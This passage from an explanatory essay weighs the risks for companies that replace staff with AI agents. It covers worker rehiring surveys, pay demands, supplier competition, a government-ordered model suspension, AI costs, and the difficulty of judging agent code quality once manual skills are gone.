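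Surveys of workers are less convincing. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes one by SHL, which sells hiring tests, covering 2,036 people in the US and UK. Nearly one in five American respondents said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. That share of the US workforce would be about 30 million people, but Bussewitz describes AI-related cuts as affecting tens of thousands, so many respondents probably read the question loosely.

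It is also unclear what companies pay to get people back. In SHL's survey, 51% of returning workers wanted a substantial raise and 42% wanted assurances about their job security. Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of the cuts by hiring abroad or at lower wages. Pay could rise for some jobs and fall for others, since an engineer who knows why a part kept failing ten years ago can ask for far more than a support worker whom the company can replace with someone cheaper.

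### Is this kind of dependence unusual?

Specialization always makes people depend on others. A bakery can't generate its own electricity or mill its own flour, and would be poorer if it tried. On this view, a company that can no longer program by hand is in the same position, and has little to worry about while agents are cheap and many suppliers compete. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* argues that markets stay open when customers can easily swap one component for another, and counts MCP as progress toward that. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* adds that a company holding a model's weights can run and adapt the model without its maker, so it might be able to stop relying on that maker, though not easily.

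Having several suppliers helps when one fails. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models, and the company disabled both for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models and its rivals' models stayed available. A customer that kept its own instructions and memories could have carried on with a different agent the same day.

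Competition among suppliers offers less protection to a company that can't work without an agent. Every supplier's agent might make the same kind of mistake, or a shortage of computing power might lead all the suppliers to raise their prices. Heavy use can be expensive even without a shortage. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, according to The Next Web.

The bakery also knows at once when its power fails, whereas a company with no programmers left may not notice that its agent's code is getting worse. It would also struggle to judge whether another agent's code was better. Competition pushes suppliers to do good work only if their customers can recognize it, so a supplier can more easily keep a customer that has lost its manual skill.
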